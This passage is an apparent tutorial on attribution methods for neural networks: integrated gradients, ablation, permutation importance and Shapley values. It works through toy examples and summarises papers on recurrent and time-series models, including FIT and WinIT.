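The two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat. Suppose the baseline, a resting beat, is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the beat to explain is (0, 0, 2, 0). Subtracting the baseline from the beat to explain gives (0, −1, 2, 0), which looks like two differences, a missing peak and a new one. Shifting the baseline by one step gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so the only difference left is that the peak is higher. Getnet and colleagues try every shift within one heartbeat, multiply each shifted baseline by the beat to explain, entry by entry, and keep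 the shift whose products have the largest sum.

This makes it much clearer what the scores measure, which is how the signal differs from the same heart at rest. But the formula selects the sum with the largest absolute value, so it could select a baseline that matches the target only when flipped upside down. Each segment also gets its own shift, so the output at the baseline may vary between segments, which Ouyang and colleagues warn makes scores hard to compare.

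### Changing the path instead

Other fixes keep the baseline but change the path from it to the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the least important pixels first, whereas IG's straight path changes them all together. Changing pixels in this order is meant to avoid the steep, erratic gradients that make IG scores noisy.

In the toy network, with a baseline of zeros, a path built on this rule would raise x_1 before x_3 because x_1 has the lower slope (0.25 against 1), and x_1 would get the whole score. If x_1 were recorded in units ten times as large, its value would be 0.4 and its slope 2.5. The path would then raise x_3 first and give it the whole score. The straight-line path gives each input 0.5 in either unit, so its scores don't depend on the choice of unit, as the axiom of affine scale invariance requires.

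Blur IG starts from a blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. This avoids the need to choose a baseline colour, but it still relies on the assumption that absence means a loss of detail.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how credit is divided at each step of the path. They measure how much the output changed over the step and give entry i the share

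w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the slope for entry i and τ is a setting that controls how evenly the credit is spread. On image networks, with a black baseline, the scores were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the image as those of the next-best method. They also matched the location of objects about 24% better. In tests that remove or restore pixels in order of their scores, the average lead was only 0.44%.

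The toy network shows a drawback of this stability. With zeros as the baseline and τ = 3, the value that Myana and colleagues found effective for several networks, the scores of A are 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40. They add up to 1, and the blind spot has disappeared. But x_2, which is 0 in both A and the baseline, now gets a higher score than x_1, which supplied half of h_3. An input that had no effect on the network's output would also get a positive score, because exp(0) is 1. As τ grows, all the scores approach the same value whatever the network computes. Such scores would be perfectly stable, so stability is weak evidence that a score is right.

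None of these changes makes up for a bad baseline. If the baseline is the mean sequence, the toy network's output stays at its cap along any path that only raises entries towards A, so all the scores remain zero.

### Two models that agree on all real data

Many baselines create inputs unlike any in the training data, and there is a long-running dispute about whether scores should depend on how a network responds to them. The same question arises when shuffling forces a network to extrapolate. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) offers an example small enough to solve by hand. A series has two steps, and the second is always a fixed multiple of the first, x_2 = δ·x_1. Two models forecast the next value:

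f_1 = β·x_2

f_3 = β·x_2 + γ·(x_2 − δ·x_1)

On real data the bracket in f_3 is always zero, so f_1 and f_3 make identical forecasts. Yet in the paper, the average IG score of x_1 is 0.00 in f_1 and 0.20 in f_3. The scores differ because IG multiplies the distance of x_1 from its baseline by the slope for x_1, which is zero in f_1 and −γ·δ in f_3.

In this example of ablation, β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the input is (2, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. Both models output 1 for this input.

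- Replacing x_1 gives (0, 1). The output of f_1 stays at 1, while that of f_3 rises to 1.5, so x_1 scores 0 and −0.5.
- Replacing x_2 gives (2, 0). The outputs are 0 and −0.5, so x_2 scores 1 and 1.5.
- Replacing both gives (0, 0). Both outputs are 0, so the pair scores 1 in each model.

Single-entry ablation gives the same scores as IG because both models are linear. Ablation evaluates the models at (0, 1) and (2, 0), which are impossible inputs because they break the rule x_2 = 0.5·x_1. IG evaluates them only on the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), where every point satisfies the rule. The models give the same output at all of these points, but their slopes for a single entry differ, because the slope for x_1 measures what would happen if x_1 changed while x_2 stayed fixed. A realistic baseline and path therefore do not guarantee that scores reflect only realistic behaviour.

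### Should such models get the same scores?

According to the July 2026 paper, models that agree on all real data must get identical scores, and x_1 should score 0 in both f_1 and f_3. There is a good case for the general principle, because training included no inputs that break x_2 = δ·x_1. The models' behaviour on such inputs may be an accident, and someone who wants to understand actual forecasts has no reason to care about it.

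A third model, g = βδ·x_1, reads only x_1 but also makes the same forecasts on all real data. The principle therefore requires f_1 and g to get the same scores, so no method that follows it can credit x_2 in f_1 and x_1 in g. The paper's second requirement is that an entry score zero if it adds no information about the output once the other entries are known. Since each entry determines the other, both would score zero in all three models, yet the paper's diagrams show the forecast depending directly on x_2.

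Shapley values calculated from conditional averages also treat the three models alike, but they share the credit. For the input (2, 1), with data that average zero, the scores of x_1 and x_2 are:

| Method | f_1 | f_3 | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG or single-entry ablation, zero baseline | 0, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| Ablation with conditional samples | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley values from conditional averages | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

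Only the scores in the first row distinguish the models, which can matter, for example, if the sensor fails. If x_1 then reads 0 while x_2 stays at 1, f_1 still forecasts 1, f_3 forecasts 1.5 and g forecasts 0.

Methods that draw realistic replacements can also miss a dependence that shows up in real data. The paper tested another model, f_2 = β·x_2 + γ·x_1, on a series in which x_2 varies randomly around δ·x_1. Here x_1 affects the forecasts, and IG gave it a score of 0.40. FIT and a related method, WinIT, correctly gave x_1 a score of zero in f_1 and f_3, but they also gave it 0.00 in f_2. Dynamask, which replaces entries with smoothed values, gave x_1 only 0.01 in f_2.

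### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither answer is right in general. They compare two kinds of Shapley value. Interventional values replace the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which can create impossible inputs. Observational values use conditional averages, as in the last row of the table, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is β_i·(x_i − μ_i), its coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean. IG and ablation give the same value when both use the mean as the baseline.

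Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. When they included it in the observational calculation, it received credit because it is correlated with the inputs. That credit misdescribes the model's formula, but they suggest it could help detect bias, since a model can still depend on a sensitive feature through correlated ones after its developers have removed it.

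To test the case for being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression on loan data. For each applicant, they ranked the features by both kinds of score and replaced up to ten of them with their mean values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because a feature's interventional score in such a model is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its mean. The experiment does show which score to use when an applicant asks what would change the bank's decision, although applicants can't change some features, such as their age.

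In the opposing case, from cancer research, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Observational scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had left out in favour of closely correlated ones. A biologist choosing genes for further tests wants to find those genes even if the model didn't use them.

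When the model was changed to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, interventional scores identified a similar number of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. For scientific discovery, the training method may matter as much as the attribution method.

If the features are independent, the two kinds of score are the same. Entries in a time series rarely are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model's inputs in terms of independent factors. In the forecasting example, one could describe each series by x_2 and the deviation r = x_2 − δ·x_1, which is zero in all real data. The models become f_1 = β·x_2 and f_3 = β·x_2 + γ·r. With a zero baseline, IG gives x_2 a score of 1 and r a score of 0 in both models, and the slope for r still shows how each model would react to a faulty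 sensor. But describing the series by x_1 and r would give x_1 the whole score, so someone still has to decide which description is natural.

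## When the three scores agree and when they differ

In the forecasting example, integrated gradients (IG) and ablation agreed on each model because the models were linear. They disagree when entries interact or are redundant with each other. Permutation importance can rank features differently even in a linear model.

### Linear models

Consider a model F(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + c and a baseline b. The slope for x_i is w_i everywhere, so IG multiplies w_i by the entry's distance from its baseline value. Ablation replaces x_i with b_i and leaves every other term alone, so the output falls by the same amount:

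IG_i = ablation score of x_i = w_i·(x_i − b_i)

*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) derives this IG score for any baseline, so the two methods only need to use the same one.

With squared error as the loss, the permutation importance of the same feature is

VI_i = 2·w_i²·Var(x_i)

where Var(x_i) is the feature's variance over the dataset. This is Hooker and Mentch's formula for least squares, divided by the number of examples. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derive the same expression for new data, assuming that the model has learned the true coefficients. For other linear models, a more general formula from Fisher and colleagues implies an extra term, 2·w_i times the covariance between the feature and the model's errors. This term explains why x_1 scored 0.018 and not 0.02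 in the earlier example of a model that predicted 0.1·x_1 + 0.9·x_2.

Permutation importance depends on how much a feature varies over the dataset, whereas the other two scores depend on its value in one example. Suppose a linear risk score adds 5 points if a patient takes a drug that one patient in a thousand takes, and 0.5 points for each standard deviation of temperature above the average. The baseline is a patient with an average temperature who does not take the drug. For a patient who takes it and whose temperature is one standard deviation above average, the scores are:

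| Feature | Weight | Variance | IG or ablation for this patient | Permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | 5 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The drug matters ten times as much as temperature for this patient, but it matters only a tenth as much over the whole dataset. Shuffling the drug column changes the records of only about two patients in a thousand, so it adds little to the average loss.

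The gradient score can differ from IG and ablation even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments, x_1 and x_2, that are worth a total of 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2 after ten years. The second has the larger slope, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000.

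Ancona and colleagues prove that IG, single-entry ablation and gradient × input are equivalent in linear models. IG and ablation also agree on any additive function, even a nonlinear one such as x_1² + x_2³, because each entry has its own term, which changes by the same amount whether or not the other entries change. In this example, gradient × input gives x_1 a score of 2·x_1², twice what x_1 adds to the output.

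### Interactions

The simplest interaction is a product, such as f = x_1·x_2. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6. With a baseline of zeros, the slope for x_1, which is x_2, averages 1.5 along IG's path, so x_1 scores 2·1.5 = 3. The slope for x_2 averages 1, so x_2 also scores 3. Ablation gives each entry 6, because setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero. Its scores add up to 12, twice the output.

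Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, trace such differences to a single choice. They split the output into effects that each entry has on its own and interaction effects that need several entries. For two entries, the interaction effect is

F(both) − F(x_1 only) − F(x_2 only) + F(neither)

where "only" means that the other entry has its baseline value. In the product this is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. Ablation gives the whole interaction effect to every entry involved. IG divides it in proportion to the entries' powers, at least for smooth functions, and Shapley values divide it equally.

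Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a cost or payoff among players. The formula for an entry's average effect, over every order in which the entries could be added to the baseline, is

s_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of entries that does not include i, |S| is the number of entries in S, and n is the total number of entries. v(S) is the network's output with the entries in S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley to distinguish it from versions that represent absent entries by averaging over data.

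The methods score four small functions as follows, all with a baseline of zeros:

| Function and input | Output | IG | Ablation | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x_1·x_2 at (2, 3) | 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| x_1²·x_2 at (2, 3) | 12 | 8, 4 | 12, 12 | 6, 6 |
| (x_1 + x_2)³ at (5, 1) | 216 | 180, 36 | 215, 91 | 170, 46 |
| min(x_1, x_2) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Sundararajan and Najmi use the cube to contrast IG with Shapley values. IG's scores are in the same 5:1 ratio as the entries, as proportionality requires, but the Shapley values are not. The methods differ because they take different routes from the baseline to the input, which are opposite corners of a box. Shapley values average over routes along the box's edges, changing one entry at a time, while IG follows the diagonal. If each entry changes in two equal steps instead of one, and the steps can come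 in any order, the Shapley values become 175 and 41. With more, smaller steps, they approach IG's 180 and 36.

Deng and colleagues consider it unfair for the shares of an interaction to add up to more than the interaction itself. IG and Shapley values meet this standard, but ablation does not. The standard applies to methods that divide the output among the entries. Ablation instead measures how removing an entry changes the output, and in the product, removing x_1 does lower it by 6.

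Permutation importance also counts interactions more than once. Suppose a network has learned the product x_1 x_2 exactly, and x_1 and x_2 are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Shuffling either feature raises the squared error by 2. Shuffling both together, so that their values stay paired, also raises it by 2. The separate scores add up to 4, twice the joint score.

### Bottlenecks

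The function min(x_1, x_2) describes a bottleneck. For example, a factory that needs one engine and one body for each car can build only one car from one engine and three bodies.

IG gives the engine all the credit because x_1 is always the smaller entry on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Ablation gives each part 1 because the factory can't build a car if either part is missing. Shapley values give each part ½, the average over the two orders in which the parts can be added, because the part added second completes the car and gets the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and input and call the choice between IG and Shapley values somewhat subjective.

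The choice is easier once the score's purpose is clear. A manager who wants to build more cars should buy engines, in line with IG's scores. A manager who wants to know which supplier could halt production needs the ablation scores. Two suppliers who have agreed to split the proceeds by what each adds, averaged over both orders of arrival, need the Shapley values.

IG's scores can also jump at a bottleneck, where the output is the minimum of two inputs. Moving from (1, 1.01) to (1, 0.99) shifts all the credit from x_1 to x_2, although the output barely changes. The Shapley values stay close to ½ for both inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues object that several methods that pass scores backwards through a network credit only one input of a minimum. They designed a rule for their own method, DeepLIFT, that gives each input half the credit.

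### Redundancy in the toy network

A bottleneck needs both entries, but in sequence A of the toy network, either x_1 or x_3 is enough. The scores from the previous sections, with zeros as the baseline for IG, ablation and Shapley values, are:

| Score | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_1 and x_3 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient score, sequence A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG, sequence A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
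| Ablation, sequence A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values, sequence A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, both sequences | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional permutation, both sequences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LOCO with squared error, both sequences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The ablation scores follow from Deng and colleagues' arithmetic. Each of the two entries raises the output by 1 on its own, but together they raise it by only 1, so their interaction effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. An entry's ablation score is its own effect of 1 plus the whole interaction effect, which gives 0. Its Shapley value includes only half of the interaction effect, which gives 0.5.

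IG and Shapley values agree here only because x_1 and x_3 each supply half of h_3. In the sequence (8, 0, 1), x_1 supplies two thirds of h_3, so IG gives x_1 a score of 0.67 and x_3 a score of 0.33. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, since either entry alone brings the output to its cap.

The match between IG and permutation importance is a coincidence too. IG's 0.5 is half of A's output, while the permutation score of 0.5 comes from the error that the swap causes in sequence B. Multiplying the network's output and the targets by 10 would raise the IG scores to 5 but the permutation scores to 50, because the squared error would be 100 times larger.

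Permutation importance detects redundant entries in this dataset because B contains neither of them, so swapping one in changes B's output. Conditional permutation does not allow that swap, and LOCO retrains the network, which can then use the remaining entry.

### From local scores to a global score

To compare IG or ablation with permutation importance over a whole dataset, a user has to combine many local scores into one. Averaging the signed scores can give zero even for a feature the model relies on. In a linear model with the data's mean as the baseline, feature i scores w_i·(x_i − μ_i), where w_i is its weight and μ_i is its mean. These scores average to zero over the dataset, however large the weight. The same happens in the toy dataset with expected gradients, which use both sequences as baselines. The entries of sequence A score 0.25, 0 and 0.25, and those of B score −0.25, 0 and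 −0.25, so each entry averages zero.

Averaging absolute values prevents this. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) compares that average with the variance of the scores. The variance gives large scores more weight, and in the linear model above it is w_i²·Var(x_i), half the permutation importance.

Some researchers want opposite signs to cancel. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) selects input channels in two ways. One averages the absolute scores to find the most active channels. The other takes the absolute value of the average signed score, which gives lower scores to channels with mixed signs on the grounds that their role is uncertain. But a channel can also have mixed signs when the model uses it consistently. If high temperatures always raise a predicted risk and low ones always lower it, temperature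 will get both positive and negative scores when the baseline is the average temperature.

*AtP* (2024), which estimates how much the components of a language model affect its output, averages absolute effects because positive and negative ones often cancel. It measures the problem with a cancellation ratio:

1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of their absolute values)

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of 3 and −1, it is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. When the ratio is high, a signed average would understate the component's importance.

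Averaging absolute scores can still hide a feature that rarely matters. The drug in the hospital example scores 5 for one patient in a thousand and 0 for the others, so its mean absolute score is 0.005. The largest individual scores would show that the drug matters for some patients.

None of these averages takes account of whether the predictions are right. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, bring in the targets by weighting each example's IG score by how far its target y lies from the mean target μ_y:

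IGC_j = E[IG_j·(y − μ_y)] / (σ_F·σ_y)

E is the average over the dataset, and σ_F and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the targets. Because IG is complete, these scores add up to the correlation between predictions and targets. In the toy dataset they are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which add up to a correlation of 1. Entries whose IG scores cancelled in the signed average now get positive scores, because their IG scores are positive when the target is high and negative when it is low.

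Negative scores are harder to interpret. Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of an image from a viewer's brain activity, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the true values. The early visual area V1 had a strongly positive score, while its neighbours V2 and V3 had negative scores. Lelièvre and Chen think that V2 and V3 probably correct an overestimate from V1, so removing them might not improve the predictions.

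A negative score does not show that removing an input would reduce the loss. Suppose the target s has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a network receives x_1 = 2s and x_2 = s and predicts x_1 − x_2, which is exactly right. The scores are 2 for x_1 and −1 for x_2, but the network relies on both inputs. Setting x_2 to its average of 0 would double every prediction, and the permutation importance of x_2 is 2. The correlation between the predictions and the target would still be 1 without x_2, because correlation ignores errors of scale.

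### Which question each score answers

*GRANITE* (2026) counts two scores as disagreeing only if they describe the same behaviour of the model and the same unit, such as a single feature, but treat absent features or interactions differently. So IG and ablation disagree about a product of inputs, but IG for one patient and permutation importance over a hospital's patients do not disagree, because they describe different things.

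Sarpong and Commey argue that, even for scores of the same kind, asking which one is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. The factory example suggests that a practical purpose can often settle the choice. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) recommend defining the task first, and find that running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can work better than many attribution methods once the task is defined.

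*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) recommends that researchers use several attribution methods because each measures something different. A claim that a network's explanations are stable means little unless it names the method that produced them.

Using several methods can also reveal how a network combines its inputs, because certain gaps between the scores have likely explanations that a user can check:

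| Pattern | Likely explanation | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High IG score, ablation score near zero | Another entry can take this one's place | Remove both entries together |
| Ablation scores add up to much more than the change in output | Several entries are each necessary | Add each entry to the baseline alone |
| High local score, low permutation importance | The feature matters in few examples, or moves outputs without improving accuracy | Look at the individual scores and losses |
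| High permutation importance, low LOCO score | Other features carry the same information | Retrain without the whole group |

Some disagreements come from calculation errors. If an input differs from the baseline in only one entry, IG and ablation must give that entry the same score in any network for which IG's completeness holds, because both scores equal the whole change in output. A user can test this on an LSTM by changing one entry of the baseline sequence. If the scores still differ when IG is computed with enough steps, the software contains an error.

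## Scoring inputs across time in a recurrent network

Because an early entry reaches the last output only through the hidden states in between, the chain rule turns its slope into a product:

∂y/∂x_t = ∂y/∂h_T · [∂h_T/∂h_(T−1) · … · ∂h_(t+1)/∂h_t] · ∂h_t/∂x_t

Here T is the last step, and the bracket contains one factor for each of the T − t steps between the entry and the end. With several hidden units, each factor is a matrix. If the factors are mostly below 1, the slope shrinks exponentially the further back the entry is, a problem known as the vanishing gradient. In the toy network, each factor is 0.5 as long as the output is below its cap. If its sequences were longer, an entry 20 steps before the end would have a slope of 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth.

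### The forget gate

The LSTM's cell state gives information a more direct route. With the gates held fixed, each step multiplies the old cell state by the forget gate f_t. The hidden state is h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t), where o_t is the output gate, so along this route

∂h_T/∂c_t = o_T · (1 − tanh²(c_T)) · f_(t+1) · … · f_T

The forget gates make up nearly the whole product, and small differences between them matter a great deal over many steps:

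| Forget gate at every step | Product over 20 steps | Product over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Ismail and colleagues also conclude that the forget gate controls how much of an early entry's slope survives, but their approximation exaggerates the loss. It multiplies by o·(1 − tanh²(c)) at every step, although the cell state passes from step to step without going through the output gate. With forget gates of 0.99, output gates of 0.5 and a cell state near zero, their formula gives about 3 × 10⁻³¹ over 100 steps, while the product above gives 0.18.

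### Forgotten inputs and hidden inputs

A low gradient score for an early entry may be correct. In the long version of the toy network, an entry 20 steps back has the value 4, and changing it to 0 lowers the output by 0.000004. Ablation and integrated gradients (IG) both give this score, because the network's state retains almost nothing of the entry. If the entry should matter, the problem is in the network rather than in the scoring method.

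The score may instead be low because a gate has levelled off. Consider an LSTM cell that records alarms over 100 steps:

c_t = c_(t−1) + σ(20·x_t − 10)

Suppose an LSTM cell reads 100 inputs and outputs its final cell state. Its forget gate and new content are fixed at 1, and its input gate is σ(20·x_t − 10), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An alarm sounds at step 1, so x_1 = 1, and every later input is 0. The alarm opens the input gate and raises the output by almost exactly 1. But σ is equally flat at 0 and 1, so the output's slope is only 0.0009 for x_1 and for each of the 99 zeros. Gradient scores are therefore the same for the alarm and the silence after it. With a baseline of zeros, IG and ablation both give the alarm a score of about 1 and every other input a score of 0.

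Replacing the early entries and running the network again shows which explanation applies. Replacing a whole stretch at once is safer than replacing single entries, because either of two early entries may be enough without the other.

IG can also give early content a low score when nothing has vanished. Suppose x_1 supplies the content and each of the next 19 entries acts as a forget gate, so the output is x_1·x_2·…·x_20. With all entries at 1 and a baseline of zeros, IG divides the output equally, so x_1 scores 0.05 and the 19 gate entries share the other 0.95. This is a legitimate way to share credit, but someone looking for the original signal could easily overlook x_1.

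### Signals placed early, in the middle and late

Ismail and colleagues tested gradient scores on their 100-step artificial sequences. Each sequence was random noise, with 1 added to a block of entries in one class and subtracted from the same block in the other. The block covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They trained a standard LSTM and a modified version, described below, on each dataset:

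| Position of the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Middle | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Late | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

We can learn little about gradient scores from the early result. With two classes, 53.4% accuracy is close to guessing, so the LSTM had not learned to use the signal, and accurate scores would not have highlighted it. In the more important middle result, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the signal, yet its scores did not reflect this.

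However, the overlap is a harsh measure. It adds up the smaller of the score and the absolute input value at each entry, then divides by the sum of the larger ones, so noise outside the block counts against every map. If the block covered a tenth of the grid, even a map with 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere would have an expected overlap of about 0.09. Very small scores also produce an overlap near zero, whatever their pattern. A second measure, the distance from the correct map, equals 1 for a blank map. The LSTM's map had a distance of 1.003 for the middle signal and 0.985 for the late one, so it was barely better than a blank map even when the signal came at the end.

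Long chains of factors may not be the only cause. The researchers also tested the LSTM with a max-pooling layer, which passes on each hidden unit's highest value from any step and so gives early steps a short route to the output. The network classified the early signal with 99.9% accuracy, but the overlap was still only 0.002. Flat activation functions could explain this, and so could max pooling, since it passes each unit's slope back to only one step.

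Stronger evidence comes from brain scans of people performing tasks. Each recording had a task period followed by a rest period. Networks trained only on the rest periods did no better than chance, so those periods contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring entries came from them. Removing the top 10% of entries by the LSTM's own scores reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the top 10% by the modified network's scores reduced it by 6%. The LSTM was therefore using entries that its own gradient scores had missed.

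All these tests used plain gradients, not IG. Ismail and colleagues chose plain gradients to represent more complex gradient methods, but the alarm example shows that IG can find an input that a plain gradient misses.

### Changing the network to improve its scores

The modified LSTM uses input-cell attention. At each step, the cell receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, instead of only the current one. A small network inside the model calculates the weights:

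A_t = softmax(W_2·tanh(W_1·X_tᵀ)), M_t = A_t·X_t

X_t contains the inputs up to step t, softmax makes each row of weights add up to 1, and the mixture M_t replaces x_t in the LSTM's equations. This gives every input a short path to the last step, so its gradient does not have to pass through the whole chain of time steps.

When the signal's position varied from sequence to sequence, the modified LSTM reached only 77.6% accuracy, while an LSTM with ordinary self-attention over its hidden states reached 100%. Combining the two kinds of attention gave an overlap of 0.124 for the early signal but only 0.014 for the middle and late ones. Accuracy was at least 99.9% in all three cases. Applying input-cell attention only at the last ten steps made the scores fade more slowly, but they still disappeared.

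In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) describe saliency-guided training, which changes how a network is trained but keeps its architecture. For each training example, the procedure finds the entries with the lowest gradients and replaces them with random values from the feature's range. It then adds a penalty to the loss if the network's output changes. The network learns to give similar outputs with and without those entries, which should push the gradients of irrelevant entries towards zero.

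In a repeat of the early, middle and late test, an ordinary LSTM's scores improved as the signal moved later, but a guided LSTM's scores showed no such bias. Results were less encouraging on a harder benchmark of ten artificial datasets. The researchers compared each method's precision, roughly the share of its high-scoring entries that were informative, with that of random scores. The precision of the LSTM's gradient scores was 0.113 below random with ordinary training and 0.119 below with guided training. For IG, guided training narrowed the gap from 0.083 to 0.024. Guided training also doubles the memory needed, and training an image network took about three times as long.

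Neither remedy helps explain a network that is already in use. Guided training also discourages a network from relying on any entry with a low gradient, even one with a large effect, like the alarm. Scores may improve after such training partly because the network has stopped using inputs whose effects don't show up in gradients.

### One entry, a window or a whole series

Ablation and permutation scores depend on how much of a series the user changes at once. For example, *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), a test of networks that predict how long an engine will last, sets three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero.

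For permutation importance, Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, swap a whole series or a window of it between examples, and they also shuffle the order of values within a window. Each change does a different kind of damage. Suppose one patient's heart rates are 82, 95 and 118, and another's are 70, 71 and 72:

| Change to the first patient's record | New heart rates | What it disrupts |
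| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap step 2 | 82, 71, 118 | The series jumps down and back up |
| Swap steps 2 and 3 | 82, 71, 72 | The series jumps at the edge of the window |
| Swap the whole series | 70, 71, 72 | The series is realistic but may not fit the patient's fever |
| Shuffle the order | 118, 82, 95 | The values are the patient's own, but the trend is gone |

Swapping single entries damages autocorrelation, the similarity between nearby values in a series, and can make an important series look irrelevant. Suppose a network correctly predicts the average of ten heart-rate readings. Each reading has a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.9. With squared error as the loss, swapping one reading gives a score of 0.02, so the ten separate scores add up to 0.2. Swapping five readings together gives 0.46, and swapping the whole series gives 1.82. Swapping a single reading barely matters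 because the other nine still give nearly the same average. Shuffling the order within the series gives a score of 0, which is correct because an average doesn't depend on order.

Sood and Craven first swap the whole series. If this raises the loss significantly, they search for the window that matters. They find the longest stretch at the start of the series whose score is negligible, do the same at the end, and keep what lies between. They then shuffle the values within that window to test whether the network uses trends or only the values themselves.

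In simulations with 10 features and 20 steps, this method found 93% of the relevant features, and 4% of the features it reported were irrelevant. Swapping single entries found 84%, with 16% of those reported being irrelevant, and took four times as long. But the simulated models were formulas in which each relevant feature had exactly one important window, as the method assumes. If a network used the start and end of a series but not the middle, the search would return the whole series. The method also requires series of equal length with matching time steps. Swapping windows between two heartbeats that are out of phase would create a beat with two peaks or none.

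Sood and Craven also tested an LSTM that predicts deaths in intensive care from 76 features over 48 hours. The method selected 31 features, and nearly all their important windows were in the later part of the stay. An LSTM retrained on only those windows performed almost as well as the original, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.836 against 0.838 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Retraining on randomly chosen features and windows gave an average of 0.801. Sood and Craven think the last hours matter most because signs of approaching death appear late. The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that the LSTM failed to learn from earlier readings.

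### Effects that arrive later

Some networks produce a new output at every step, such as an hourly risk estimate. Anyone reporting a score for such a network has to state both when the reading arrived and which later output the score explains.

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) looks at the output from the same step. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, define the score of a set of features S at step t as

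score(S, t) = KL(p_t ‖ p_(t−1)) − KL(p_t ‖ p_S)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The network's prediction is p_(t−1) before the new readings arrive and p_t afterwards. To compute p_S, the network is given the new readings in S, while a second network generates plausible values for the other features from the past and S. The predictions are averaged over several such samples. The score is the part of the change in prediction that S can account for without the other new readings.

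Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in one hour. The first term is 1.15. If the new temperature alone would have raised the risk to 0.7, the second term is 0.12 and temperature scores 1.15 − 0.12 = 1.03. If the new heart rate alone would have raised it to 0.3, heart rate scores 0.35.

The formula does not capture delayed effects. If a reading arrives at step 5 but doesn't change the prediction until step 7, then p_5 equals p_4 and the first term is zero. The second term is subtracted and is never negative, so the reading's score can't be above zero. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that FIT covers only immediate effects and suggest that others extend it.

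Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, do this with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). To score a feature's reading at step a for the output at a later step b, they subtract one ablation score from another:

score(a, b) = i(a…b) − i(a+1…b)

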